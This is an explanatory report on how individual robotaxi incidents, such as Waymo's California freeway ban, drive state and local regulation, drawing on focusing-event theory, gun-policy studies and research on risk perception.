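# How single incidents shape city and state regulation of driverless cars

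## Who has the power to regulate a driverless car

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver on board. The largest American operator is Waymo, a sister company of Google. In August 2026 California let Waymo extend its service into new parts of the state and add a new model of vehicle. In November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways after several of them had driven into active construction zones. Waymo says the cars on the closed stretch of freeway hit nothing and hurt nobody, and that its fleet's crash rate has stayed below that of human drivers. A few events can outweigh millions of uneventful miles partly because of psychology and politics, and partly because the law gives different offices different powers over the same car and allows each to consider only certain things.

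Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by mid-November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Counts vary with how areas are defined. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 operating areas, five of which had freeway trips (the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin). Smaller rivals include Tesla and Zoox, an Amazon company whose vehicle has no steering wheel. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that once competed with Waymo in San Francisco, took its cars off the streets in 2023.

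Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 on a scale maintained by the standards body SAE International. In a Level 2 car, the software steers and brakes, but a person has to watch the road the whole time. Many private cars on sale today work this way. A robotaxi is Level 4, which means it needs no human driver as long as it stays within conditions its maker set in advance, such as a mapped area, certain kinds of road or a range of weather. Regulators call these conditions the operational design domain. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere, but nobody sells one yet.

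### Federal, state and city powers

In the United States, the federal government has traditionally regulated the vehicle, while the states have regulated the driver through licences, registration and the rules of the road. A robotaxi fits this division badly because its driver is part of the vehicle.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal agency responsible for vehicle safety. It writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set requirements for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and it investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls. Most of the standards assume a human at the wheel, according to *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. NHTSA has been gradually removing that assumption. In June 2026 it dropped the requirement that an autonomous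 vehicle have a foot-operated brake, and on 30 July it allowed Zoox to run 2,500 vehicles for two years, under closer federal oversight, even though they do not meet the standards, according to the *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, a review of that summer by the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank. But no federal standard sets how well the software must drive, and a company needs no federal driving licence for it. NHTSA mostly acts after a defect has come to light.

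With little federal guidance, the states have filled this gap, each in very different ways. How long they can continue depends on preemption, which is when a higher government removes a lower government's power to regulate something. Federal law already preempts state car rules in a narrow way. Since 1966, a state has not been free to set its own performance standard for any feature that a federal standard covers, unless the two are identical. Driving software has no federal standard, so this hardly limits how states regulate it.

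A bill in Congress would change that. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, released a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act in January 2026. It would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It would set safety standards, let makers leave out steering wheels and preempt state laws on the subject. Waymo's industry association pushed for the bill and unions resisted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House panel advanced it in February by 12 votes to 11, and Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Dingell, who had by then withdrawn as a sponsor, voted no. In the spring the bill's supporters failed to get it into the House's large transport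 package, and the Eno Center for Transportation thought it unlikely to pass in the current session.

Supporters of federal preemption argue that a company cannot sensibly build one fleet to meet fifty sets of state rules, let alone several hundred municipal ones. Even Aued (2026), in *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot*, a digest for readers who mostly want stricter control of cars, conceded that a patchwork of rules suits nobody. Opponents argue that states and cities encounter the problems first, and that a federal law that removed their rules before NHTSA had replacements would leave a gap. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, the bill would void state or local rules that prohibit deployment. It is unclear whether it would also void an order such as California's on freeways, which limits where the cars may go without banning them.

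Cities mark kerbs, set parking rules, close roads for parades, and send police officers and firefighters to deal with stalled robotaxis, but they have no say over whether robotaxis operate unless state law grants it. When dozens of stalled Waymo cars disrupted San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary asking for stricter standards. According to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), he could do little else because he had almost no authority to set such standards in his own city.

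### California's two permits

A company that wants to sell robotaxi rides in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates limousines and power companies, decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Under the DMV's rules of April 2026 and the CPUC's standing decisions, an application for ordinary passenger cars goes through these steps:

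1. The company tests its cars on public roads for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver, a trained person who can take over.
2. It tests them for another 50,000 miles with nobody at the wheel.
3. It applies to the DMV for a deployment permit, the authorisation to run driverless cars for the public. It must name the operational design domain and supply a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV issues the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury.
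4. With that permit and insurance in hand, it applies to the CPUC for the right to charge fares. The main document is a Passenger Safety Plan, which covers matters such as how riders find the right car, how they reach a human in an emergency and what the company does if somebody threatens them.
5. Before it expands into new territory it needs an amended permit from the DMV, and then, if the change materially affects the Passenger Safety Plan, CPUC approval of a revised plan.

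Under a separate pilot scheme, the California Public Utilities Commission (2022) lets companies that are still testing carry passengers, but only free of charge and without putting strangers in the same car. No step on the list involves a city or county. KQED (2025) confirmed this after a Waymo car killed a neighbourhood cat and revived demands for local control, which would let cities or counties allow, limit or ban driverless cars on their own streets.

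This procedure makes the decisions of August and November 2026 look less contradictory. The DMV had already approved Waymo's larger territory on 21 November 2025, and in August 2026 CPUC staff accepted a revised Passenger Safety Plan. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), the letter telling Waymo of the CPUC's approval, explains that staff could consider only whether the plan met the CPUC's existing requirements for the territory the DMV had approved. The November freeway order came from the DMV, which had a different and much wider question to answer.

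A protest from San Diego's regional transit agency, the Metropolitan Transit System, ran into the same limits. The agency objected that stalled robotaxis could block its buses and trolleys, citing a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco during which Waymo cars stopped in the streets. It also said that robotaxis would harm the taxi trade, and that cities and counties should have a say in whether the service comes to them. Staff ruled all of these objections out of scope. Huneycutt wrote that the DMV is responsible for road safety and that local control is a policy matter for a separate CPUC rulemaking. Waymo had argued that the CPUC settled the question of local control years earlier, when it declined to give municipalities a veto that would produce a patchwork of local rules.

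Twenty-nine organisations and individuals wrote in support, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several groups for blind people. Many argued that robotaxis would prevent collisions, but under the staff's test that argument could carry no more weight than San Diego's objections. The power cut may still have influenced the staff, who asked Waymo on 1 May for more detail on how it protects riders during major disruptions, though Huneycutt did not connect the request to the protest.

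A city can ask the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to review an approval it opposes, but the approval stays in force while the commission considers the request, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. Three San Francisco agencies filed motions on 16 August 2023, six days after the CPUC first let Waymo charge for driverless rides. Opponents of Waymo's 2024 expansion into Los Angeles and further down the San Francisco Peninsula also asked for a review, and the commissioners upheld their staff's decision.

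California has since given local officials one narrow, direct power. During an emergency, they can send robotaxi companies an electronic order that closes an area to their cars, and the companies must tell their fleets to leave within two minutes. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes both this power and the DMV's new ability to restrict a company by fleet size, place, speed or weather, which matters more for incidents in general. A regulator that can only suspend a permit or leave it alone may hesitate to act on a moderate problem. It has less reason to hesitate if it can bar a company's cars from freeways and still allow them on city streets.

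### Texas, Washington, D.C. and Illinois

Texas is a clear example of preemption. Senate Bill 2205, passed in 2017, forbids cities to regulate automated vehicles, and for some years the state required little beyond registration, insurance, a data recorder and a car able to obey traffic law. In 2025, Senate Bill 2807 added a state authorisation for commercial driverless service, which the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend or restrict. If a robotaxi causes a problem in Austin, the city council can complain and collect reports, but a binding response has to come from the state.

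In Washington, D.C., a car still needs a driver. The District has no state above it, so its council can write both permit and parking rules. In July 2026 a council committee held a hearing on a bill that would legalise commercial robotaxis, cap their number and tax each mile they drive, with the money going to the transit system and a fund for displaced workers. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, the bill's sponsor, Charles Allen, sees an advantage in learning from the cities that went first. Incidents elsewhere can therefore shape the District's law before any robotaxi has carried a paying passenger there. Illinois is waiting too. Shepherd (2026), in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*, reported that Waymo's cars were mapping the city in November while state lawmakers weighed a pilot programme and rideshare drivers warned of lost work.

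### What an incident can set off

An incident can lead to any of several responses, and they differ in who has to agree and how fast they can move:

- Permit restriction or suspension: a state agency narrows or withdraws its permission, as the DMV did to Waymo on freeways.
- Recall: the company fixes a safety defect in every affected car under NHTSA's oversight, for a robotaxi usually with new software.
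- Fine: an agency or court makes the company pay for breaking a rule, for example by reporting a crash incompletely.
- Statute: a legislature changes the law, which can also change who holds the power.
- Ordinance: a city council passes a binding local law, where the state leaves it room to.
- Non-binding resolution: a council states its view or asks the state to act.
- Voluntary change: the company alters its own service, with or without a regulator in the background.

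Two California agencies can each stop a driverless ride service, because a company needs permits from both the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission to sell rides. In 2023 the DMV told Cruise to stop its driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and the commission's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* also lists a Cruise permit as suspended. Police officers have less power. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can send the company a notice, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

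A company's voluntary changes can apply more widely than a regulator's order. Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV's November order covered only California, but Waymo also took its cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo has one fleet and one driving system, so a doubt about it in Burlingame also applies in Miami.

### Incidents and rates

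Officials who choose among these responses have two kinds of evidence, incidents and rates. An incident is a single event involving a driverless car, regardless of injury or fault. A rate is the number of crashes or injuries across a whole fleet for the distance it has driven, usually given per million miles. Analysts compare it with the rate for human drivers, ideally on similar roads. Companies cite these aggregate safety statistics when an incident makes the news.

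Suppose a driverless fleet drives 50 million miles in a year and has 100 crashes that injure someone, a rate of 2 per million miles. If human drivers on the same streets have 4 per million, they would have had about 100 more such crashes over the same distance. One more crash, however shocking, raises the fleet's rate from 2 to 2.02. The rate doesn't show what went wrong in that crash or whether every other car has the same fault. Video of the crash might show both, but it can't show how often such crashes happen.

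An estimated 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers is difficult because, as the Congressional Research Service found, researchers, companies and regulators have not agreed on how to measure the safety of automated cars. Crash rates also leave out much of what cities complain about, such as robotaxis that cause no collision but drive through closed construction lanes or stop in front of fire engines. California's new rules require companies to report immobilised vehicles, system failures and hard braking along with miles driven, which would make it possible to calculate a rate for stalled cars as well as for crashes.

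## When an event changes policy: the theory of focusing events

Officials in many fields besides driverless cars divide their attention between single incidents and rates, and researchers have spent about fifty years studying when an incident gets more of it. They call such an incident a focusing event, meaning a sudden, uncommon, harmful event that the public and officials learn of together and that puts a problem on the policy agenda, the short list of matters that officials are seriously working on. The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*.

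### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government about health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He wanted to know why officials take up an idea after ignoring it for years. To explain this, he divided policymaking into three streams of activity that run largely independently, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues describe in *During Disaster* (2021).

The problem stream contains the conditions that people want the government to address. Officials learn of them from indicators (statistics that track a condition over time), feedback on programmes they already run, and focusing events. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists often draft and argue over long before anyone in power wants them. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), the strongest proposals are fully worked out, technically viable and easy to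 implement. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure from interest groups and shifts in the public mood.

A policy window is a short period when change is possible because a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Somebody usually has to connect the three, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They are advocates who put time and reputation into a proposal and wait for a problem they can attach it to. Because the window may close within months, an advocate with a finished bill has a large advantage over one who starts writing after the event.

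In Kingdon's scheme, aggregate safety statistics are indicators. He thought that indicators often fail to get officials' attention without "a little push" from a crisis, a powerful symbol or an official's own experience. His indicators mostly measured how bad a problem was. Robotaxi companies cite their statistics as evidence that no problem exists, and that kind of evidence is harder to get onto an agenda.

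Kingdon also found that crises influenced transport policy more than health policy. Class notes on MIT OpenCourseWare attribute part of the difference to how visible and concentrated the harm is. A bridge collapse kills a group of people at once in public, while most illnesses kill people one at a time.

### Birkland's definition

Kingdon's idea was hard to test because almost anything memorable could count as a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), narrowed it to events that meet five conditions:

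- The event is sudden. Nobody has time to prepare a response, and officials can more plausibly say that nobody saw it coming.
- It is relatively rare. More than 100 people die on American roads on an average day, and hardly any of those deaths leads to a hearing.
- It does harm or reveals the possibility of harm in the future, so a near miss can qualify.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or "community of interest". Such a community can be scattered across the country, as cyclists and blind pedestrians are.
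- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, which leaves officials little chance to settle the matter quietly or to choose how the public first hears of it.

Birkland called an event that meets these conditions a *potential* focusing event, because it may still change nothing. A robotaxi incident caught on video can meet all five conditions even if no one is injured.

### Long stability and sudden change

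Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked instead why policy stays the same for so long. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, begins with nuclear power. In 1955 Americans expected it to produce electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they were just as sure that it was dangerous.

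Baumgartner and Jones explain such reversals through an issue's policy image and its venue, which reinforce each other. The policy image is the way people commonly understand the issue, and the venue is the body with authority over it, such as a city council, a state agency or a legislature. As long as an issue looks technical, a small circle of specialists can run it within a single venue with little interference. Opponents who change the image can take the dispute to a different venue, whose members have no stake in the old arrangement. Those members then hold hearings, which attract more attention and further damage the old image. After years of small adjustments, policy can change a great deal quickly. The theory is called punctuated equilibrium, and an account of it in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* traces the pattern to political institutions and the limits of human decision-making.

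Crediting a disaster with every change that follows it is risky. According to Baumgartner and Jones, public opinion had turned against nuclear power by the mid-1970s, before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

What happens to public attention afterwards was the subject of the economist Anthony Downs. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

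1. A bad condition exists and experts worry about it, but the public doesn't.
2. A dramatic event or series of events alarms the public, which also believes that somebody can fix the problem soon.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines as people get discouraged or bored, and another issue takes its place.
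5. The issue stays in the background, with occasional revivals.

Downs thought the cycle applied to problems with three characteristics: only a minority suffers from them, the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting enough to hold attention on their own. Stalled robotaxis fit this description quite well. Most residents never get stuck behind one, riders like the service, and blocked lanes soon stop being interesting as news.

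New rules can outlast the public concern that produced them. Downs noted that agencies and programmes set up at the height of concern almost always survive, and Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for evidence of this. They recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the areas where they could compare both sides of the peak, activity averaged 66% higher afterwards than before. Counting reorganisations is a crude measure of policy, and a decade is a long unit of time, but the result agrees with Downs's claim that attention falls back to a higher level than it started from.

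### Counting hearings, bills and news stories

Researchers usually test the theory by listing every event of one type over many years and comparing what legislators and journalists did before and after each one. They count news stories, hearings, bills and entries in the *Congressional Record*, the published record of what members of Congress say on the floor. They can also read hearing testimony to learn who appeared and what they asked for.

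DeLeo and colleagues used data from 103 quarters between 1995 and 2020 to estimate how much entries in the *Congressional Record* and stories in the *New York Times* rose with the number of cases of each infectious disease they studied. A typical rise in human cases of avian influenza, about eight people worldwide, was associated with about a third more entries in the *Record*. Ebola outbreaks other than the 2014 epidemic caused more than 5,000 cases in total but had no statistically detectable effect on the number of entries or stories. Congress was reacting to something other than the case count, perhaps the fear of a pandemic.

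Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the politics differed by type of disaster. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers who already worked together asked Congress for research and safer buildings. No comparable group demanded prevention after hurricanes, and the discussion tended to turn to relief money.

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is the clearest case of an event that opened a window for new policy. In March 1989 the tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress had been arguing over a law on spills, partly about whether it should override state liability rules. The spill ended what Birkland describes as a fourteen-year logjam, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Environmental groups were already organised when the spill happened, and the main proposals had been under discussion since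 the 1970s.

The accident at Three Mile Island had a weaker effect on policy. Both sides were organised in this case too, but the harm was hard to see. Opponents could call it a near-catastrophe, while the industry could say the safety systems had contained it.

Birkland's comparison suggests that an organised group matters because somebody has to explain what an event means. Officials are more likely to listen to a group that already has members, experts and contacts. Businesses that want to keep the existing rules can organise too. DeLeo and colleagues note that in a bitterly contested field each side may flood the debate with its own account of the problem, which is one reason why school shootings get so much attention and so often leave the law unchanged.

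### Mass shootings and state gun laws

The best measurement of how strongly an event can influence policy, even when statistics suggest other priorities, comes from research on guns. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) asked whether American states change their gun laws after a mass shooting. In the period they studied, about 30,000 people a year died from gunshots in the United States, more than half of them by suicide and about 0.13% in mass shootings. A legislature that set its priorities by the number of deaths would give mass shootings little attention.

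The researchers defined a mass shooting as one incident in which someone unlawfully shot dead at least four other people, with no link to gangs, drugs or other crime. At least three of the victims had to be neither relatives nor romantic partners of the attacker. They found 169 such shootings. They then collected every gun bill in the 50 state legislatures from 1990 to 2014, a total of 20,409 bills and 3,199 enacted laws.

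Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a state after a shooting with the change over the same period in states that had none. The equation estimates the expected number of bills *y* in state *s* and year *t*:

$$E[y_{s,t}] = \exp(\alpha_s + \lambda_t + \delta_s t + \beta\,\text{Shoot}_{s,t-1} + \gamma' X_{s,t})$$

α accounts for lasting differences between states, λ for whatever affects all states in a given year, and δ for each state's own trend. *X* covers other influences such as unemployment, the party in power and whether the legislature met that year. *Shoot* records whether the state had a mass shooting in the previous year, so its coefficient, β, measures the effect of a shooting. Because λ absorbs national reactions, the method misses any effect that a shooting had on every state at once.

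#### Bills

A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills in the state where it happened by about 15% in the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. The estimate is fairly imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from about 1% to 32%. Each additional death was associated with 2.3% more bills.

News coverage may be one way that shootings lead to bills. An extra hour of gun stories on the three networks' evening news in the ten days after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills. But deadlier shootings get more coverage, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the coverage from that of the deaths.

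They also put deaths in mass shootings and in ordinary gun homicides into one model, both measured per 100,000 residents. They estimated that one death in a mass shooting had as much effect on bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. Law Street Media reported a figure of about 66 from an earlier version of the study.

Neither figure is precise. The estimated effect of ordinary homicides is so close to zero that the data are compatible with legislators not responding to them at all, in which case there is no ratio. Even at the upper end of the 95% range for ordinary homicides, one death in a mass shooting has roughly the same effect as 14 deaths in ordinary homicides. The researchers add that ordinary homicides are less random than mass shootings and have different victims, so part of the gap may reflect who died.

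#### Laws

Eight readers who did not know what the study was about judged from summaries whether each enacted law tightened or loosened gun restrictions. Two of them read each summary, and they agreed only 52% of the time. The analysis therefore used the 37% of laws that both readers said tightened restrictions or both said loosened them.

In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. An average state passed a law that clearly loosened restrictions only about once every four years. There was no significant change under Democratic legislatures. The researchers found no general effect on laws that tightened restrictions, except after shootings that killed ten or more people, a result based on only 11 cases.

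In these states, mass shootings mostly helped the side that was already in power and better organised, though many people expect them to lead to stricter gun laws or no change. Gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association, the main lobby for gun owners. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that stricter gun control has since gained advocates who are ready to promote specific policies whenever the subject makes news.

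#### How far the result carries

The researchers checked the result for bills in several ways. They assigned imaginary shootings to states at random 1,000 times and found no effect beyond chance. Removing any one state changed the result little. Of 32 possible predictors of mass shootings, only unemployment stood out, and it was associated with fewer gun bills, so it could not explain the increase.

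The gun-policy result applies only partly to driverless cars. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and most bills fail. Mass shootings kill several people at a time, which very few robotaxi incidents do, and gun policy divides the parties more sharply than driverless cars do. On the other hand, an agency with power over a permit can act within days, when attention is highest, while a legislature usually has to wait for its next session. Luca and colleagues also caution that a large response isn't necessarily an overreaction, because an event may break a deadlock over a change that people had wanted for years.

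### Objections and replies

Much of the early evidence for focusing events came from tracing famous laws back to earlier disasters. This approach nearly always finds a disaster, and it leaves out those that were forgotten because no law followed. Studies can avoid this problem by starting from the events. Luca and colleagues included every mass shooting that met their definition, whether or not a legislature reacted. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019), in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, likewise stress that not every event works as a focusing event. Starting from events solves the selection problem for the larger studies, but an individual case such as the *Exxon Valdez* still can't show what Congress would have done without the spill.

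The theory also risks being circular. If an event counts as "focusing" only once policy has changed, then the claim that focusing events change policy is true by definition. Birkland avoids this by defining "potential" focusing events, using five conditions that describe the event and not its consequences. As a result, the definition can't predict which events will matter. DeLeo and colleagues accept that nobody can know this in advance, but they list factors that make an event more likely to matter: suddenness, severity, how people frame the problem, and existing institutions.

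The theory is harder to apply to slow crises. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 did not meet several parts of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It spread across the world over months, and US health officials began to act before most of the public had noticed. Yet it dominated Congress, which passed eleven related laws between March and the autumn of 2020. The researchers conclude that events and indicators lie on a continuum, and that when cases pile up quickly, people start to treat them as a single event.

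Repeated events can have a similar effect. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by Kristin O'Donovan (2017), who found that one-off events tend not to open policy windows. Windows open as experience with the same problem accumulates, which can include the experience of neighbouring places. The tenth robotaxi to enter a construction zone may therefore matter more than the first, even though it is less surprising.

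### A checklist for the robotaxi cases

The six questions below combine Birkland's definition with additions from Kingdon, Baumgartner and Jones, and the studies of actual events. They don't produce a score, and an event may lack one item and still change policy.

- Suddenness: did it happen at one identifiable moment, or did people notice it gradually?
- Rarity: does it differ from the ordinary crashes and traffic jams that people already put up with?
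- Visible victim: can the public see or name who was harmed? The *Exxon Valdez* left oiled seabirds for the cameras, and Three Mile Island left nothing comparable.
- Organised advocate: did a group with members and contacts already exist, and which side was it on?
- Ready proposal: had somebody already written the bill, rule or permit condition that officials could adopt?
- Venue with power: can the body that takes up the matter actually bind the company?

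## Why one harm can outweigh a rate

The theory of focusing events mostly concerns what officials do once an event has their attention. Psychologists, economists and lawyers have studied an earlier stage, in which people hear about an event, decide what it means and remember or forget it. Their experiments help explain why a single crash can count for more than a fleet's crash rate. Opinion polls complicate that explanation, because robotaxis have become more popular in San Francisco, where some of their most publicised failures happened.

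### From an incident to a public issue

Most collisions never become an issue. In the weeks before a Waymo car killed a neighbourhood cat named KitKat in October 2025, San Francisco's animal-control service collected the bodies of twelve other cats killed by cars. Changing Lanes' *The Death of KitKat*, a newsletter essay by a supporter of the technology, notes that those twelve got no news coverage. An incident that does become an issue usually goes through five steps, which can overlap:

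1. People learn of a victim they can name or picture.
2. Images circulate. In 2026 a Waymo car drove onto a flooded lane in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a creek. Nobody needs technical knowledge to see that this went wrong.
3. Somebody supplies a causal story with a culprit. The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989) that a misfortune becomes a public problem when people blame it on human choices and not on bad luck. A human driver who hits an animal had a lapse of attention. When a robotaxi does it, the culprit is a company that promised safer driving.
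4. The media repeat the story, and people attach other worries to it, such as lost jobs or the power of technology companies.
5. An official responds with a proposal. A reporter in KQED's *Death, Robotaxis, and a Cat Named KitKat* described how lawmakers attach a policy idea to a viral moment and ride its energy. The response is also news, so it starts another round of coverage.

The best-known experiment comparing the effects of one person's story and statistics is about charity. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut donations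 by almost a dollar per person. Giving to charity is very different from regulating cars, but the result suggests that a company's crash rate may do little to reassure a grieving neighbourhood.

### Accidents as signals

Slovic, a psychologist, spent years asking people to rate the riskiness of hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and cars. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he reported that the ratings depended on much more than the expected number of deaths. People also worried more about hazards they dreaded, especially those that seemed uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic, and about hazards that were new, invisible or poorly understood.

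Slovic concluded that an accident is a signal as well as a harm. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond their families and friends, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can alarm a whole country if people take it as a warning of worse to come, as they did after Three Mile Island. A robotaxi combines a familiar machine with an unfamiliar driver. People may take one robotaxi's crash as evidence about every robotaxi, whereas they learn nothing new about drunk driving from a drunk driver's crash.

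*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) describes how such alarm spreads. Information about an event passes through "stations", including scientists, journalists, government agencies, campaign groups and friends. Each station selects, interprets and repeats it, so the message can get stronger or weaker on the way. The public's response then has effects of its own, such as lost sales, lawsuits, new rules and distrust of related technologies. Waymo's decision to leave freeways in Arizona, Florida and Texas after California's order is an effect of this kind. Ordinary road deaths are an example of weakening, because they are so familiar that they rarely get beyond a short local news story.

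The framework is hard to test because it can describe almost any outcome after the fact. The word "amplification" also implies that there is a correct level of concern, which analysts usually take from estimates of deaths and injuries. A taxi driver who fears for her income, or a resident who wanted a vote on driverless cars, may still have judged the number of deaths correctly.

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein were more critical of public alarm. Their *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It describes a cascade in which talk about a danger makes it come to mind more easily and seem more plausible, so more people talk about it. Some join in because they know little and trust what others seem to believe, while others hide their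 doubts to avoid looking callous. Kuran and Sunstein used the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who set off these cascades on purpose. To counter such cascades, Kuran and Sunstein wanted to shield regulators from short-lived waves of alarm and give scientific assessment of risks more weight.

People also repeat a warning when the danger is real, so repetition alone can't distinguish a cascade from a public that is learning something. But if many people are hiding their doubts, anonymous polls should show much less alarm than the public debate.

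### How fast people forget a number

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, tested whether stories or statistics influence people's beliefs for longer. They analysed the answers of 985 people, recruited online, who completed two surveys a day apart. Each person read about three imaginary products, such as a restaurant, and guessed how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of each was positive. The researchers had set the number of positive reviews at random, so without further information the best guess was 50%.

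Participants then read a statistic about one product, for example that 4 out of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they read a story, a single review describing the customer's experience, such as stale fish and a rude waiter. They got no information about the remaining product. Accurate guesses improved their chance of a $30 bonus. The next day they guessed again without new information, so any change had to come from memory.

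| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in belief at once | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Average shift a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of people who recalled correctly what kind of information they got and whether it was positive or negative | 27% | 61% |

The statistic had slightly more influence than the story at first, but less than half as much a day later. By then it had lost 73% of its effect, while the story had lost about a third. The published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), gives almost the same figures, 73% and 32%. Only 7% of participants could repeat the statistic exactly.

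Graeber and colleagues traced most of the gap between stories and statistics to interference, in which people mix up similar memories. The gap widened as the number of products rose to three and then six, and it nearly disappeared among people who remembered the information. Asking people to imagine a typical review while reading the statistic helped them remember it longer, but didn't increase its influence on their first guess. Strong emotion was not essential, since people recalled 49% of stories with neutral details, compared with 27% of statistics.

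A driverless fleet's crash rate looks like any other percentage in a press release, and this experiment suggests that most readers will soon lose track of it. In a further test, stories also had a less lasting effect when they resembled each other. The public may confuse the tenth report of a stalled robotaxi with the previous nine, but a state agency keeps a file on each one. This may partly explain why repeated failures matter more to regulators than to residents.

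The experiment has limits as evidence about cars. The story and the statistic concerned different products, so participants didn't have to weigh one against the other. A sample of 13 reviews is also much weaker evidence than tens of millions of miles of driving, and a day is much shorter than a legislative session.

Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) compared false stories with false numbers. People were more confident in the beliefs they formed after the stories, even though those beliefs were further from the rational answer. The effect also appeared among people who said the story hadn't influenced them.

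### The same crash with a different driver

A robotaxi crash may also seem worse because a machine was driving. In *Machines versus Humans*, Peng Liu, Yong Du and Zhigang Xu (2019) asked people to judge crashes involving either a human driver or a self-driving car. Participants rated the self-driving car's crash as more severe and less acceptable, even when the harm was the same.

In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments from two earlier studies, one American and one Chinese, on OpenAI's language models. Like the human participants, GPT-4 blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for identical harm, but the older GPT-3.5 did not. Because the models learned from human writing, the result suggests that the double standard appears in what people write. The study adds no new human judgements, so it is a weak replication.

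The pattern has exceptions in experiments with people. In one study using six pairs of identical incidents, people blamed the autonomous vehicle more and trusted it less in five of the pairs. The result reversed sharply in the sixth, and a follow-up traced this to how far a human driver could have foreseen the incident. People seem to expect machines and humans to be good at different things, and to blame whichever one fails at something it should have managed. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* also describes the research on moral judgements of humans and machines as mixed.

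Studies disagree about whom people blame when a person and a machine share control of a car. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants blamed the machine less than the person when both had made errors, and the researchers thought the public might react too weakly to such crashes. After one real crash, attention had settled on an unfounded rumour that the driver was grossly negligent. *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes a study in which people put more blame on the automation and its manufacturer than on the driver. A robotaxi has no driver on board to share the blame, so more of it is likely to fall on the company.

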